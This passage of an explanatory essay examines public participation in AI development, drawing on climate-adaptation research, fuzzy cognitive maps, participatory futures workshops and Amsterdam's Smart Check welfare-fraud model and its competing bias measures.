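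One response is to use diagrams without simulation. Calancie and colleagues say that some specialists think simulation is essential for finding out which policies work, while others value diagrams for helping groups to learn and coordinate. In Greenville, the coalition used only a diagram at first and began to explore simulation later, when it had questions that a diagram could not answer. Jinnett and colleagues favour combining diagrams and simulation.

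This answer is good for a coalition that has to agree on priorities. It is less helpful to a developer who must decide how much weight to give a hospital stay, because a diagram can show that two things matter without showing which matters more. For the developer, participants' guesses are better than no estimate if the team tries a range of values and tells participants when the result depends on which values it uses.

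### From a diagram to a prediction

Even with an accurate diagram, developers may not know what to predict. Donald Martin, who led the original proposal, describes social conditions in *Using societal context knowledge to foster the responsible application of AI* (2023) as contested, subjective and hard to translate into the quantitative methods that machine learning relies on. The Puerto Rican diagram links colonial history, farm wages, soil and family meals, and no single target variable could represent all of these. If a developer trains a model on only one arrow from the diagram, most of what participants contributed will be lost.

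Besides helping a team choose a target, a causal diagram could help it work out why a system is unfair. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the cause may be the wrong target, biased data, or an institutional decision that the developers left out when they framed the problem.

A hospital could act on Kuhlberg and colleagues' model, even though it offers no new target for a diagnostic algorithm. The hospital could re-examine a random sample of people the algorithm had cleared, instead of waiting for patients to return with worse symptoms, and so count the missed diagnoses in each group directly. Some people who distrust doctors would probably refuse a second examination too, so the hospital might have to offer it through a clinic or community organisation they already trust.

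## What can AI learn from public participation in climate research?

Climate planners have far more experience of public participation than AI developers. At a 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that citizens should have access to environmental information and opportunities to take part in environmental decisions. In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) want the public to have more influence over AI, and argue that climate policy shows the benefits. They say there is evidence that public participation in climate policy made people more engaged, helped them understand decisions and led to better decisions.

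Climate policy may have a record of participants improving real decisions, which community-based system dynamics still lacks in AI. The only source cited for the claim about climate policy is Hügel and Davies's *Public participation, engagement, and climate change adaptation* (2020), a review of academic research.

### Does participation improve climate decisions?

Hügel and Davies reviewed research on *adaptation*, which means adjusting to the effects of climate change, for example by preparing for floods. They did not cover *mitigation*, or limiting climate change by cutting emissions, so even very positive findings would have left out a large part of climate policy.

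The review gives the claim little support. According to its abstract, research on the subject has grown exponentially since 2000, and much of it concerns risk, especially flooding. The abstract also lists gaps: disciplines don't agree on what public participation in adaptation is, and researchers describe the processes incompletely. It doesn't report that participation led to better decisions, and reviewers who had found this would have had good reason to mention it.

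Hügel and Davies also discuss a "paradox of participation". Parsons, Godden and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory approaches to climate adaptation, resilience, and mitigation*, use the same phrase for projects that make communities responsible for coping with climate change but give them little control over the outcome. A year after their review, Davies and Hügel (2021) cited it in *Just Adapt* to support the point that participation in adaptation planning is "often limited in practice". None of this refutes Whittlestone and Clarke, because participation could still work well in the few places that try it properly. But researchers can hardly have shown what participation generally achieves, since they don't agree on what it is.

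Some evidence suggests that participants learn. Davies and Hügel ran six sessions with a class of 15- and 16-year-olds in a part of inner-city Dublin that floods from the sea, from rivers and after heavy rain. They found that the students knew more afterwards about climate science and how governments make climate policy. But six lessons should increase students' knowledge anyway, and these students had no planning decision to make.

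Better decisions are much harder to demonstrate. Researchers would need to know what officials would have decided without the public, and whether that would have turned out worse. The evidence can also take a very long time to arrive. Suppose residents persuade a town to build defences against a flood that has a 2% chance of happening in any year. The chance of at least one such flood in the next ten years is about 18%, so the town probably won't learn within a decade whether the residents were right.

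Few climate researchers seem to have tested whether public participation helps. Burton and Mustelin (2011), in *Planning for Climate Adaptation*, complained that tests of its supposed benefits had lagged behind the claims. *Beyond participation* (2020) found little empirical evidence of what citizens' involvement contributes to sustainability when cities use nature to adapt to climate change. Bruley, Scolobig and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing stakeholder engagement in climate adaptation*, are more positive, citing research suggesting that well-designed engagement makes projects more relevant and acceptable to local people. They also warn that engagement doesn't guarantee success, and that regulation or financial incentives may be more efficient when a government has to act urgently or build on a large scale.

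Whittlestone and Clarke could fairly claim that participation in climate adaptation can teach people things and may make plans more acceptable. It is still largely unknown whether participation makes the plans better.

### What 187 papers found about power

Parsons and colleagues asked whether participation challenges existing power or reinforces it, and sorted their findings into three types. About 35% of the papers clearly described *domination and exclusion*, in which officials, experts or local elites kept control. Another 13% described *transformation and emancipation*, in which power moved towards people who had lacked it. *Negotiation and contestation* falls between these two types. In it, people push for more influence, usually in a process that someone more powerful set up.

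In Virginia, for example, local adaptation planning favoured wealthy white residents over poorer Black communities. In Fiji, the government appeared to give villagers a say in whether to relocate, then coerced them into moving. A more successful project in Bangladesh brought women and elders into decisions about water as equal partners. It settled a conflict between water users and, unlike earlier schemes, directly benefited women.

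These percentages don't measure how often participation fails, because of how Parsons and colleagues chose the papers. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for English-language articles published between 2015 and 2020. According to their supplementary material, the first search required the words "climate", "power" and "resilience", along with terms from longer lists of topics and social inequalities, and found 80 relevant articles. A second search without "resilience" added 122. After reading all 202, they kept 187. The main article gives 1,247 as the initial number of results, and the supplement doesn't explain how that figure fits with its own counts.

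Requiring the word "power" probably had the most effect on which papers the search found. Academics are probably more likely to write about power when a council ignores poor residents than when it holds a routine but useful meeting about drains. The search may also have favoured success stories somewhat, since its wildcards would have matched "empowerment". It is most likely to have missed ordinary participation that was neither scandalous nor empowering.

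The 187 papers also include literature reviews, theoretical essays and a study of drought in southern Africa between 1505 and 1830, so they do not represent 187 separate projects. Some evidence fits more than one category. Parsons and colleagues cite the same paper on farming in Malawi as evidence of both power-sharing and exclusion, the latter because village leaders and experts selected non-disabled men to take part.

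The coding was careful. At least two researchers read each paper several times and settled disagreements by discussion, and a small panel of outside specialists commented on the early results. The researchers developed the categories from the papers instead of fixing them beforehand, which is a reasonable way to explore a varied literature. But another team, especially one less interested in emancipation, might have categorized the papers differently.

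The review's comparisons are more useful than its percentages. It found that participation was more often transformative when marginalised groups had started it themselves, and that transformation was more common in adaptation than in mitigation. States or companies tended to run mitigation projects, such as wind farms and carbon offsetting, from the top down. When Indigenous and rural communities in Mexico and Brazil resisted large wind and hydropower projects, attempts to negotiate typically led to more conflict or to repression.

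Other reviews suggest that even projects that favour participation rarely let residents choose the problem. Sartorius, Geddes and colleagues (2024), in *Participation and co-production in climate adaptation*, examined 60 studies of coastal and island communities in Europe. Researchers mostly used conventional methods to extract information from residents and put more emphasis on producing knowledge than on other results. Demo Finland's *Democratic practices climate change adaptation* (2026), which covers six African countries, describes progress in letting communities identify and advise on particular investments, but the communities had no control over the programmes' strategic direction.

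### Imagining the future in two Irish towns

In *participatory scenario planning*, residents or other non-experts help write and compare several possible futures. The organisers usually start with a decision, such as how to protect a coastal town until 2060. Participants list the forces that could affect it and choose two that are important but hard to predict, perhaps how fast the sea will rise and how much money the government will provide. Each could turn out high or low, and the combinations give four futures. Participants describe life in each one, then look for measures that would work in all four. A sea wall that needs constant repair would fail in the two futures where money is short, but a ban on building in the lowest streets would help in every one.

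Residents can add things that a flood model omits, such as who will check on an elderly neighbour when the road is flooded. They can also question whether flood protection is the right problem to focus on, for example by arguing that without jobs the town will be empty by 2060, however good its defences are.

*Imagining climate resilient futures* (Flood, Rogan and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this in two Irish towns, with 20 people in Athlone and 22 in Ballincollig. Each group spent one weekend exploring what climate change and sustainability meant to them and what future they wanted, and a second working out scenarios and ways to get there. Experts gave three presentations, but the organisers kept about 80% of the time for discussion. The process focused more on designing a desirable future than on preparing for several uncertain ones, so it was better suited to setting goals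 than to testing plans.

Each group ended with a ballot on its recommendations, which gave everyone an equal say and removed the pressure to agree. The researchers found four themes: climate policy in general, a strong local economy, social vibrancy and a healthy environment. If residents had only been able to choose between flood defences, the researchers would not have learned that residents saw the economy and social life as part of the same problem.

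The researchers then turned the residents' ideas into 12 statements and sent them to policy makers and academics in a *Delphi* survey, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Each round drew 21 responses. The experts could agree, disagree or suggest new wording, and the researchers revised the statements between rounds based on their answers.

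That step could expose ideas that no government department was able to carry out. It also gave the experts a chance to change what the residents had meant, and the survey panel was made up of experts, not residents. AI developers face the same difficulty when they turn a community's goal into a target variable. "People should be able to stay in their homes" might become "no new contact with a shelter within 12 months", which would count someone sleeping in a car as a success. A simple safeguard would be to let the people who voted for the original version vote again on the reworded one.

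### Maps that a computer can run

A *fuzzy cognitive map* is a causal map in which each arrow has a weight between -1 and 1. The engineer Bart Kosko introduced the method in 1986. Like a causal loop diagram, the map shows what people think causes what, but the weights also show how strong they think each effect is. Researchers can therefore compare one person's map with another's and use a computer to work out what each map implies.

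Each concept on the map has a value, and the computer updates the values in steps. To find a concept's next value, it multiplies the current value of every other concept by the weight of the arrow from that concept, adds the results and squashes the total so that it stays within a fixed range:

Aᵢ(t+1) = f(Σ wⱼᵢ Aⱼ(t)), summed over every concept j other than i

Here Aᵢ is the value of concept i, wⱼᵢ is the weight of the arrow from concept j to concept i, and f is the squashing function. A common choice for f is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which keeps every value between -1 and 1, so zero can stand for no change from today.

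Suppose an official draws a map of what would happen if the government turned a wetland into a nature reserve. The reserve would increase tourism (+0.5) and reduce grazing (-0.6). Tourism and grazing both raise villagers' income (+0.8 and +0.3). The computer holds the reserve at 1 and starts everything else at 0.

In the first step, tourism becomes tanh(0.5) = 0.46 and grazing becomes tanh(-0.6) = -0.54. Income stays at 0 because tourism and grazing hadn't changed when the step began. In the second step, income becomes tanh(0.8 × 0.46 + 0.3 × -0.54), or about 0.21. Nothing changes after that, so according to this map the reserve would make villagers somewhat better off. The figure is useful for comparing maps, but it doesn't represent a sum of money, and a step doesn't represent a specific length of time.

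In *Ecosystems in the Mind* (1999), Uygar Özesmi used the method to study conservation, not climate change, in the Kizilirmak Delta, a wetland on Turkey's Black Sea coast. Villagers, members of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and government officials drew maps of the delta and what affects it. The villagers' maps were more complex than the other groups' and had more variables, including more of the forces that control the delta.

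This is good evidence that the villagers had something to add, because officials using only their own maps would have left out things that residents thought important. It doesn't show that the villagers were right about the additional causes.

Researchers often combine people's maps by averaging the weights, which can hide a serious disagreement. Suppose a villager accepts everything on the official's map except the effect of tourism on income. The official gives it +0.8, because visitors spend money. The villager gives it -0.4, because outsiders would own the hotels and drive up land prices. The average is (0.8 - 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.2.

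| Map | Effect of tourism on income | Predicted change in villagers' income |
|---|---|---|
| Official's | +0.8 | +0.21 |
| Villager's | -0.4 | -0.33 |
| Average of the two | +0.2 | -0.07 |

The official expects the reserve to make villagers better off, and the villager expects it to make them worse off. The averaged map predicts that it will hardly affect them, which neither person believes. Anyone who saw only the average could not tell this disagreement from a case where both people had each chosen +0.2.

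The average also depends on who attends. With three villagers who each give a weight of -0.4 and one official who gives 0.8, the average is (0.8 - 0.4 - 0.4 - 0.4) ÷ 4 = -0.1, so tourism now appears to do slight harm. An organiser could change the sign by inviting more people from either side.

It is better to run each group's map separately and investigate where they disagree. Here, someone could find out who owns the hotels near existing reserves. An AI team could investigate disagreements in the same way before choosing a target. If county officials think a jail booking is strong evidence that a person needs housing, but people who have lived in shelters think it mostly reflects where the police patrol, the developers should look at policing before they settle on a compromise weight. Published maps also help participants notice when a developer has ignored them.

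### A climate assembly

A *climate assembly* is a form of deliberative democracy in which a representative sample of the public learns about climate policy, discusses it and votes on recommendations.

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which considered climate change in 2017, had 99 members who reflected the country's voters by gender, location and social class. Parliament had asked it how the state could make Ireland a leader in tackling climate change. Members could not replace that question, but it was broad enough for them to discuss anything from buses to cattle. They approved 13 recommendations. One was a tax on greenhouse gases from farming, which the government did not adopt.

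Davies and Hügel point out that the assembly represented only people old enough to vote, although children will live with climate change for longest. Anyone could send in a written submission, but of the 1,185 received, 153 came from groups and only three from organisations representing young people. Davies and Hügel also note that Ireland won international praise for the assembly while remaining one of Europe's laggards on climate action. The praise was for how the assembly reached its recommendations and is not evidence of lower emissions.

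A citizens' assembly is better suited to deciding questions such as whether a county should use AI to allocate housing at all than to choosing a target variable. Allegheny County has about 1.2 million residents, so a random sample of 99 would probably include nobody from the 2,000 or so households assessed for housing in 2019. Members could hear from homeless people as witnesses, but those witnesses would not have a vote.

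### Which lessons apply to AI?

Climate adaptation usually concerns a particular place. *Resilient futures of a small island*, a study of Tenerife, describes a project on Rottnest Island in Australia in which researchers used Google Earth to help local people identify spots at particular risk. The Dublin students likewise used a map to find out whether their homes would flood. People who share a flood plain can recognise their common interest and organise, but patients whom a health-risk algorithm has passed over are scattered across a country, and most don't know that the algorithm exists. Whittlestone and Clarke write that it can also be hard to tell whether AI or some other change in society has caused an effect. An organiser would therefore have to find the affected people and show them what is at stake before they could discuss it.

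A public authority also tends to be in charge of climate adaptation, sometimes with a legal duty to listen. Irish law entitles young people and the groups that represent them to comment on local area plans, and Sartorius and colleagues note that many European countries have adopted the principles of the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to take part in environmental decisions. Whittlestone and Clarke write that technology companies make many of the most important decisions about AI without having to open them to public or even government scrutiny. Patients can't remove a software company's product manager the way voters can remove a council that ignores a residents' panel.

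Commercial AI has more in common with wind farms than with flood planning, because a company or a distant government often controls the project, it may have promised investors a result, and most of the benefits may go elsewhere. Parsons and colleagues found that participation was weakest in this kind of project. Whittlestone and Clarke draw their evidence from a review of adaptation, so anyone applying the lessons of climate policy to AI companies should expect worse results than adaptation has had.

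AI systems that public bodies buy are a better match. Allegheny's housing tool serves one county, a public department owns it, and local people can complain to elected officials. Before signing a contract, such a department could require the contractor to let applicants help choose the system's target. This would give participants some of the leverage that planning law provides, without waiting for a new law on AI.

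People who discuss climate change can also often work from a shared physical model. A resident and an engineer may disagree about which street to protect but accept the same projection of how high the water will rise. AI developers have no comparable model of what makes a person homeless or a worker good at a job. This makes discussions harder to settle but gives participants more to contribute, because the developers' theory may be little better than theirs. A shared model can also narrow a discussion too early. If every meeting begins with a flood map, people may find it hard to argue that rent is the real problem, or to make connections as wide-ranging as those in the Puerto Rican food workshop.

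AI systems change much faster than coastal risks. The Irish researchers surveyed their experts in late 2020 and published the results in 2023. The towns' risks changed little in that time, but a company could have replaced an AI model several times, as Upstart did with its lending model. Organisers could respond by asking people about the parts of a system that change slowly. From 2020 through the 2025 update, Allegheny County kept its aim of housing the people at greatest risk of harm but changed the target variables. Participants who had helped to define "harm" in 2020 could have used that definition to judge the new targets. Some researchers also run scenario exercises about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

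AI developers can find out whether participation works sooner than climate researchers can. A town may wait decades for a flood to test its plan, but Allegheny's tool predicts events within 12 months. A county could ask a group of applicants to choose one target for prediction and its developers to choose another, then apply both to past cases and see whom each would have housed. It could then interview the people whom only one of the targets had ranked highly, and check its own databases, to learn how their year had gone. Climate researchers have rarely been able to make such a comparison, but a county would need little more than some staff time and a few hundred interviews.

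## How can people take part in decisions about AI that does not exist yet?

A county can test a new target on its past cases, but there are no records of what a system does before anyone has built it. People who want a say that early have to rely on guesses. If they wait until the effects are clear, the system may be very hard to change. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) takes this timing problem from David Collingridge's 1980 book on the social control of technology.

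Suppose Allegheny County wanted an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to interview people applying for housing. Applicants would have the most influence before the launch, when nobody would know whether they would confide in the agent or hide things from it. Five years later the county might know, but by then it might have let its interviewers go and built its scores around the agent's records, which would make the decision harder to change.

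### Experts find the warning sign, then the public debates it

Cremer and Whittlestone want the public to debate an AI application when it is close enough to discuss but not yet in use. To find that moment, they propose looking for early warning signs, which they call "canaries" after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. Organisers first choose an event that concerns them, such as AI becoming able to manipulate voters cheaply. Then there are three steps:

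1. Experts name milestones on the way to the event. Organisers should ask them about what they know well, so they might ask machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day. Each limit becomes a milestone for AI to reach.
2. The experts map which milestones depend on which. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. Experts can draw separate maps and merge them through discussion, or draw one together and vote if they can't agree.
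3. They pick out the milestones that unlock many others, or that block the only route to an important one. These are the warning signs.

Organisers could then hold a citizens' jury or a similar event about each sign, especially with people whom the technology is likely to affect.

In one of their two examples, Cremer and Whittlestone look for signs of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant work. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts from fields including computer science and neuroscience about what was holding machine learning back. Their answers gave more than 30 milestones, including grammar, common sense and conscious perception.

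One of the three warning signs on the resulting map is "flexible memory", the ability to store knowledge, find it again and use it in new situations. Five later milestones depended on it because Cremer and Whittlestone expected it to help AI systems reinterpret old information, learn from changing data, keep learning over time, cope with delayed rewards, and reason by analogy.

The number of arrows on a map depends partly on how finely experts divide the milestones. Learning from changing data and learning over time are very similar, and if the experts had treated them as one, flexible memory would have unlocked four milestones instead of five. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that revising a map later could change which milestones count as warning signs.

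### Would a warning have left time for debate?

AI has passed several milestones on the 2021 list. In late 2026, AI systems write grammatical prose, follow the characters and themes of long texts, answer questions about pictures and prove mathematical results that mathematicians had been unable to prove. Flexible memory is harder to judge, because chatbots can look up notes from earlier conversations, but developers still mostly retrain a model when they want to change what it has learned.

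On the map, grammar and mathematical reasoning both depended on another warning sign, the ability to form abstract representations and attach symbols to them. Models are now good at grammar and mathematics, so if the map was right, this sign must have appeared first. But researchers never agreed on when it did, and they still argue about how far models have this ability. People can't use a sign to start a debate if they recognise it only afterwards, so experts would need to specify a test for each sign.

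Fluent writing by language models would have been an easier milestone to notice. Models could produce convincing paragraphs by 2020, about two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That is long enough to recruit a citizens' jury, hold it and publish its advice, so there was probably time for a public debate about chatbots, if somebody had known which milestone mattered and a public body had been ready to act on it.

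Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method assumes a delay between milestones, and that one advance could quickly lead to others. A jury recruited only after a warning sign appears might then report too late. A public body could save time by recruiting participants and agreeing what it will do with their advice in advance.

None of this is a fair test of the whole method, because Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves as an example and never claimed it was definitive. Their other illustration, on voter manipulation, is more practical. They suggest interviewing people who run online political campaigns about the technical limits they face. If voters stop replying when they realise they are talking to a bot, then bots getting better at conversation would be an early warning sign. Most people could discuss that without technical training.

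In both illustrations, experts frame the question before the public takes part. A jury convened to discuss bots in elections may find it hard to say that it is more worried about bots in benefits offices. Cremer and Whittlestone recognise this limitation and suggest that citizens affected by technology could help identify the initial areas of concern.

### Asking people to write the future

Other researchers begin with people's own accounts of what might happen. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked residents of the European Union in summer 2023 to write a short story of about 300 words on how generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, might harm the news environment in five years' time. These participants wrote alone and online, unlike the residents of the two Irish towns, who spent two weekends planning together. The researchers removed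 stories that were off topic or that an AI tool had probably written, which left 119: 35 by news consumers, 41 by people who had worked in journalism, marketing or creative writing, and 43 by people in information technology.

All three groups wrote about job losses, misinformation and falling standards in the media. News consumers wrote more than the others about addiction, depression and not knowing what to trust. Technology workers were the most likely to mention hacking and to propose technical fixes. One writer described a journalist who must choose between using an unreliable AI tool and doing slower research himself. Kieslich and colleagues found little in existing expert lists of AI risks about dilemmas like this or about the economic pressure on media workers.

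The participants also suggested remedies that the researchers had not seen in discussions of the EU's AI law, such as letting only vetted people use generative AI or keeping it out of news about politics and war. The researchers also asked about a rule that the law did propose, labelling AI-made content. Of the content creators, who would have to do much of the labelling, 29% thought it would not work, compared with 18% of the technology workers and 15% of the news consumers.

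This study is good evidence that stories can add detail to an expert list, but weaker evidence that ordinary people see risks that experts can't. Each group had to write about a main character who matched the group (a news consumer, a content creator or a technology developer), which probably accounts for some of the differences between them. The expert lists also covered AI in general, while the stories were about news. A fairer comparison would give experts the same writing task. About 70% of the writers had a degree and almost 90% were white, so the study provides little evidence about people with less education or from ethnic minorities.

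In *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), 106 people in the United States wrote stories about personal chatbots. They could describe good or bad effects, and some stories included both.

| Effects of chatbots | Stories about effects on individuals | Stories about effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 47 | 5 |
| Undesirable | 40 | 26 |

Participants imagined chatbots that encouraged lonely people, helped with diets or saved time at work. But when they wrote about society, they mostly imagined unemployment, misinformation and people losing touch with one another. So a company that asked each user what would be useful might hear few of the objections the same people would raise if asked what kind of society they wanted. This matters for a general-purpose model, which is built for many uses, because it has no single target variable for anyone to challenge.

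Most participants worried less about chatbots malfunctioning than about what would happen to people who relied on them. Kieslich and colleagues contrast this with the EU's AI law, which focuses mainly on making the technology itself safe. Relying on a chatbot could leave people with fewer friends even if it passed every safety test.

White participants described undesirable effects in 59% of their stories, compared with 44% for other participants. This surprised the researchers because AI has a record of discriminating against people of colour. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason to ask a group what it fears rather than guess.

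### Building the future in a workshop

Workshops let people question one another, which they can't do when writing alone. In the second half of 2024, Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags held one-day workshops with 284 people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia, described in *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*. Each workshop covered either generative AI or software that analyses faces. Participants received reading material beforehand and tried out free tools on the day. Each small group then picked one of three topics and a question, such as what would happen if the police adopted facial analysis. The group mapped the consequences, voted on which mattered most, and decided whether the technology could be part of a future it wanted. If so, the group worked backwards from that future to identify the measures it would require.

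Depending on the country, 75% to 100% of those who discussed facial analysis said it could be part of a desirable future if it met certain requirements. For generative AI, the range was 96% to 100%. Over 90% in each case wanted legally binding rules. People can easily approve of a technology on the condition that its faults are removed, so the requirements are more informative than the approval. The requirements included privacy protection, opt-outs, and a continuing role for the public in decisions by governments and companies.

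*Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes two workshops that gave people more freedom to decide what an AI system should be for. The participants, eight in one workshop and six in the other, included priests, journalists and retirees. They completed stories about AI agents, then used materials such as Lego, Play-Doh and scrap paper to build models of agents they imagined. They made 14 models and described how each might help or harm the community it was for.

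At a third workshop, 43 people, including government officials, AI experts and representatives of charities, placed some of the models on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 and assessed whether they could work. This was a sensible way to find out which ideas were practical, but each workshop had new participants. As in the Irish study, the people who came up with the ideas did not help assess them. Schneiders and colleagues think it might be better to involve the same people throughout.

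Visions of the future can also hide disagreements. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where leaders from several sectors imagined a future in which developers share AI models responsibly. Their attempt to turn these hopes into actions revealed that some saw openness as a goal in itself and others only as a means to something else. Organisers who stop once everyone has described a future they like may miss such conflicts.

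### Has imagining the future changed a decision?

Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 computing papers, published between 2015 and January 2025, that used scenarios to explore new technologies. They sorted the papers by the four modes of participation that Delgado and colleagues identified.

| Mode of participation | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Consult | 21 |
| Include | 13 |
| Collaborate | 17 |
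| Own | 5 |
| No participation | 3 |

In 20% of the papers, only non-experts created the scenarios. These included all five papers in which participants owned the process. In one of the five, members of the ovaHimba, an Indigenous people of Namibia and Angola, walked through their communities together and discussed the green energy technology they would like. The review covers only one digital library, so it may have missed projects that community groups ran without computer scientists. People can also own a scenario without any power over the company that builds the technology.

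A review of exercises in which members of the public imagined the future suggests that they often give participants little power. In *Public participation in futuring*, Barendregt, Bendor and van Eekelen (2024) examined 85 accounts of such exercises, on subjects ranging from cities to food. Using Arnstein's ladder, they judged that 44 were tokenistic and 16 gave citizens real power. They could not place the other 25. In many of the tokenistic exercises, the public took part only after the organisers had set the goals and before experts interpreted the results. Participants had little or no say in whether anyone acted on their ideas.

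In one of the exceptions, citizens of the Austrian town of Korneuburg persuaded their local government to draw up a mission statement for urban planning. They kept much of the control through a steering committee on which they could vote. This is stronger participation than a workshop at which a council promises to listen, because the citizens helped decide whether there would be a plan and how to make it.

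The AI exercises have had weaker links to decisions. Kieslich and colleagues, Ullstein and colleagues, and Schneiders and colleagues all hoped to inform policy or design, but none describes a government or company that had agreed to use the results. There is no good evidence that these exercises changed a decision, although ideas can influence officials in ways that are hard to trace. Cremer and Whittlestone are more optimistic about public deliberation in general, and point to Taiwan's success with open consultations on technology policy.

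Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, tried to produce results that officials could use more easily. Lay people read short AI-written stories about harms from generative AI in the media and proposed who should do what about each harm. A second group rated the proposals, and an AI model summarised the results in one-page fact sheets for policy makers.

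A minister is more likely to see a fact sheet than 119 short stories, but experts had made important choices before the public saw anything. The researchers ranked possible harms by severity and other measures. A policy expert on the team then replaced three of the top ten, including changes to job roles and one group's monopoly over opinion, with harms that seemed easier to address through policy. That may have made the advice more practical, but participants could not argue that the law should address the harms the expert had removed.

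A decision-maker could instead promise to consult people again when a warning sign appears. For example, Allegheny County could ask people who have applied for housing which future uses of AI worry them most. If they chose automated interviews, experts could identify the technical advances that would make them possible. The county could then commit to reconvening the applicants when a product had those advances, and to signing no contract until the applicants had reported. This would combine the two approaches, with applicants choosing the concern and experts watching for it.

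### Publicity and unfamiliar technology

Critics may say that people who imagine the future mostly repeat what they have read in the news, and the 119 stories partly support this. Job losses and disinformation appeared in every group, which Kieslich and colleagues find unsurprising because the public debate is full of both. No story mentioned the environmental harms of AI, which experts often list but the public heard much less about. Schneiders and colleagues worry that media coverage offers people only doom or utopia.

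Kieslich and colleagues argue that a scenario can be useful without being realistic, because the hopes and fears in it are real and can show researchers where to look first. They also value ideas that few participants mention. One person in the chatbot study feared for the future of religion, and another thought chatbots could help people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to organise their days. Each idea suggests a group that researchers could talk to next, even though neither shows what will happen.

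Organisers can also give participants ideas that the news has neglected. Ullstein and colleagues handed out cards about risks from academic research, and their participants did raise environmental concerns. The cards may have prompted this. If so, organisers can influence what people worry about when they fill gaps in people's knowledge. Schneiders and colleagues admit that their own introductory talks may have nudged participants. Organisers could test for this by asking people about their concerns before and after presenting any material.

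People also find it hard to judge a technology they have never used. Letting them try it, as Ullstein and colleagues did, is a good solution when a version already exists, but nobody can try an agent that companies might build in 2035. Still, people don't always need to understand a technology to say what they would refuse to hand over to it. A person who has slept in a shelter can explain why they would tell some things only to another human, even if they have never spoken to an AI interviewer. They are less able to predict whether they would get used to talking to one.

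Experts also have trouble predicting the future. Cremer and Whittlestone note that experts disagree widely about when AI will reach important milestones, and Kieslich and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who develop an AI system tend to be too optimistic about it. The news stories are set five years ahead, in 2028. Researchers could then compare the foresight of the story writers and the experts by checking which harms appeared in the stories, which appeared on the expert lists of 2023, and which had happened.

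## What happened when affected people were involved in AI projects?

Most of the exercises about future AI had no link to anyone who could act on the results. Four other projects dealt with systems that somebody was planning, building or already using. Their outcomes differed greatly, largely because of which decisions were still open when participants joined and who had the authority to stop the project.

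### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application for irregularities and can refer it to the city's investigators. They can ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes turn up at the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would eventually take over the caseworker's first check. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, which MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated together.

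Amsterdam said it wanted to help applicants as well as save money. People who receive too much social assistance have to pay it back, and the city wanted to keep them out of debt, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025). Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases. They projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

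The developers trained the model to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy", using 3,400 past investigations and 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and how many addresses they had on file. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the city admitted the labels were open to subjective interpretation. So the model learned what investigators had considered worth investigating, which is a proxy for whether an application was wrong.

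Benefit recipients had the most at stake, and they had a formal voice through the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 recipients, advocates and interest-group representatives that advised the city on welfare. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, two years after the design work began. They explained the model's purpose and data and answered questions, and two more meetings followed. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s.

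In March 2022 the council told the city that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". A website where the city publishes research, openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. It thought the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic control. It also thought the model used too much personal data for too little gain, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Officials could reply that they were also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt too.

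The developers removed age and other variables that might have introduced bias, and cut the number of variables overall. But the city continued, and the council ended its involvement after six months.

The city's analysts ran the first model in May 2022 on about a year of recent applications, and investigators checked its results without any consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against people without Dutch nationality, but the size and even the direction of the bias depended on how the analysts measured it. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

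| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the second measure, which spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. The choice is defensible, but welfare recipients might have had strong opinions about it, and the Participation Council had left two months before the results came in.

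To correct the bias, the developers gave less weight in training to past cases where people with a non-Western nationality had submitted applications that deserved investigation, and more weight to cases where their applications had not. They did the opposite for people with a Western nationality. On the city's chosen measure, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. But another gap widened, as parents became even more likely to be flagged by mistake.

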